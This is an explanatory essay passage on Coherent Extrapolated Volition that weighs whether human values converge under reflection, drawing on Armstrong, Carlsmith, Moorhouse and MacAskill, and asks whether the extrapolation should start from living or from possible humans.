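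The wish to become a better person could make someone's extrapolated choices easier or harder to predict. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer, so extrapolation makes his choice easier to predict. But someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may have to settle that question before millions of other questions, and each answer to it could lead to a different life.

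### Agreement in daily life and disagreement about the universe

Stuart Armstrong thinks reflection may make people's values diverge. In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014), he imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a utilitarian who wants as much total happiness as possible. You could learn very little from their ideologies about whether they are polite or kind to the people around them, but more about how they vote and which charities they support. Their ideologies would matter most if each of them could redesign the universe, and nearly every one of the universes they designed would be hellish for the others.

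Armstrong describes this as a difference between near mode, in which people think about concrete situations, and far mode, in which they think about distant or abstract ones. He believes people are much more alike in near mode. He expects extrapolation to bring out our far-mode ideals, because it builds on our wish to be better people. He suggests reversing the order, so that the machine finds what people have in common before extrapolating it.

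If the machine looked for shared values before extrapolating, the choice of base would matter more in one respect. If Dr. Evil had already changed everyone alive to love him, the machine would find that shared love before extrapolation could correct it. A base of all possible humans would avoid this, but the machine might find little in common among them beyond a liking for food, safety, company and ordinary decency.

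A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's own says that Armstrong has the wrong kind of extrapolation in mind. The AI should model a fundamentalist as someone who expects the same events that the AI expects, and find out how he responds to particular situations he could live through. It should not tell him that God doesn't exist and then model him shouting back. Far mode would then play little part. The writer had not worked this out when designing CEV, and was still unsure how to weigh people's stated decisions against their urges.

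Others disagreed about why people get along in daily life. One reader credited social pressure, which can make people behave alike long before it makes them value the same things. If so, possible people from another society might agree with one another as much as we do and still disagree with us. But if people agree because they have similar innate responses to a crying child or a broken promise, the agreement should extend to most possible humans.

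Another reader mocked this hope by pretending to share it. He wrote that his opponents disagree with him only because of deprived childhoods, bad mathematics or neuroses, so extrapolation will of course cure them. A more hopeful reader thought people don't need identical values, because they can cooperate on a joint goal, and history suggests they have become better at this. Merely possible people might also be willing to cooperate, but they can't offer the living anything in return.

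### Whether small differences grow

Joe Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) applies a common worry about AI to humans. Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence whose values differ slightly from ours could produce a worthless future. For example, one that didn't care about boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with such a future, or with one in which everyone lived in a pleasant simulation. If they would still be content with it after reflection, Yudkowsky's argument implies that their values could produce a future as worthless as one made by an AI that wants paperclips.

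The worry arises because two ways of judging futures can agree about familiar cases but disagree about the extreme ones that very hard optimisation can reach. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split towards opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness and those who want only to minimise suffering often think and live in similar ways. But given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might leave it empty.

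Whether a small difference becomes a large one depends on the kind of difference. Suppose Alice and Bob each score a million possible futures, and their scores have a correlation of about 0.9. If they differ through many small tastes, so that all the scores follow a bell curve, Bob would give Alice's favourite future about 90% of the score he gives his own favourite, however many futures they searched.

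In another version, the correlation is almost the same, but Alice and Bob each have a rare passion. They score ordinary features identically, again on a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. One future in a thousand contains something worth ten extra points to Alice and nothing to Bob, and a different one in a thousand does the same for Bob. Alice's favourite future would almost certainly contain her passion and lack his. Bob would give it about 3.2 points, roughly a quarter of the 13.2 or so he would give his own favourite. Similar everyday values are therefore compatible with either result.

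Carlsmith calls it a convenient empirical hypothesis that humans would converge enough to avoid the problem, and he thinks nobody has shown that they would. Selfishness is a simpler difficulty, since Bob and Sally may each want what is best for themselves, however much they learn. If there are no moral facts, people reflecting on their values also lack the kind of correction that reality provides for mistaken beliefs about physics.

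He doesn't accept the bleakest conclusion, that each person could trust only themselves with the future, and perhaps only their present self. He thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI. Another critic notes that the bleak view seems to make ordinary births a threat, because each adds a person whose values differ from ours. Few people think they would be better off if the Earth had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion.

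That comparison is less reassuring about widening the base to include possible people. People who are born add work, inventions and friendship as well as new values, while possible people would add only their votes and whatever the machine learns by modelling them. There is therefore less to make up for the control the living lose.

### What agreement among the living can show

Nobody can observe what people would want after centuries of reflection, so the evidence comes from how people's values vary now and how they have changed. The World Values Survey has collected data on people's values in about a hundred countries since 1981. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports the survey's findings that countries tend to move from traditional to secular values as they industrialise, and that people tend to give less priority to survival and more to self-expression when their economies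 later come to rely on services and knowledge.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who wrote the essay, accept that values seem to be converging but doubt that this will lead everyone to the same final view. They consider several explanations for the trend, and each has a different implication for possible humans:

- Liberal values may have spread through historical luck. If China had industrialised first, or Germany had won the Second World War, another set of values might have spread, and people from those histories might disagree with us.
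- Industrial societies may favour such values because they work well economically. Possible people from other industrial histories would then tend to share them, but people from farming societies might not.
- Trade and the fear of war may push countries to conform. Each connected world might then reach its own agreement.

We can't use the survey to determine which explanation is right for people outside our history, because all its countries share that history. It also records what people value now, before any extrapolation. The results are better evidence that the values of people from different living cultures can change in the same direction than that the values of people from another history would change that way too.

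Moorhouse and MacAskill give other reasons not to infer too much from present agreement. Almost everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for nearly any purpose. Once a superintelligence has provided plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasure might choose a life of uninterrupted bliss, while someone who thinks a good life means satisfying one's desires might find that life empty.

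People may also agree because they are pressured to. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church told its members to give up polygamy, which it had defended for decades. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Political pressure seems to have changed what later generations sincerely believed. In a history where the pressure went the other way, a possible Mormon might defend polygamy just as sincerely.

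The essay compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 2.8 kilometres apart after 100 miles. People alive today have done little moral reflection, so the similarity of their values now is little evidence of where further reflection would lead them.

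The comparison to walkers assumes that nothing draws them together. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, people's values would tend to converge on them. CEV also lets people influence and correct one another during the extrapolation, but people from different histories would have to meet for this to bring their values closer. If the machine modelled each history separately, the people within each group might come to agree with one another but still want very different things from the other groups. If it modelled them all together, they might influence one another, but the result would depend on how the machine arranged the meeting and whose arguments people heard first.

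Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many oppressed groups improved other people's morals by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens and people who never exist can't do this, so living people might agree after long reflection and still share a blind spot about possible people. Their agreement would be weak evidence that including possible people makes no difference, because those best placed to object would have had no part in it.

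### Different answers that are all good enough

Two sets of humans could lead CEV to different answers without either answer being a disaster. One of CEV's defenders imagines a thousand copies of a thoughtful person living comfortably together and discussing what the AI should do until a large majority supports a plan. A slightly different discussion might produce a different plan. The defender would still be happy with a random choice among the plans these discussions might produce, because all of them would be far better than a universe of paperclips.

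How much the base matters also depends on how much the machine does. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity might want only emergency help from CEV and prefer to shape its own future. He thought even a rough model of people might be enough to identify some of that help. Almost any large group of humans, actual or merely possible, would probably support preventing extinction and curing painful diseases. Such groups are more likely to disagree about how many people should live, which cultures should survive, and what to do with distant galaxies.

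He also suggested that the machine might compare different starting procedures and their results to see whether one stood out as best. With a workable definition of possible humans, it could also compare the results of starting from living humans and from possible ones. The practical dispute would end if both gave the same answer. If they differed, the machine would still need somebody's standard to decide which answer was better, and a standard taken from the living might favour their own.
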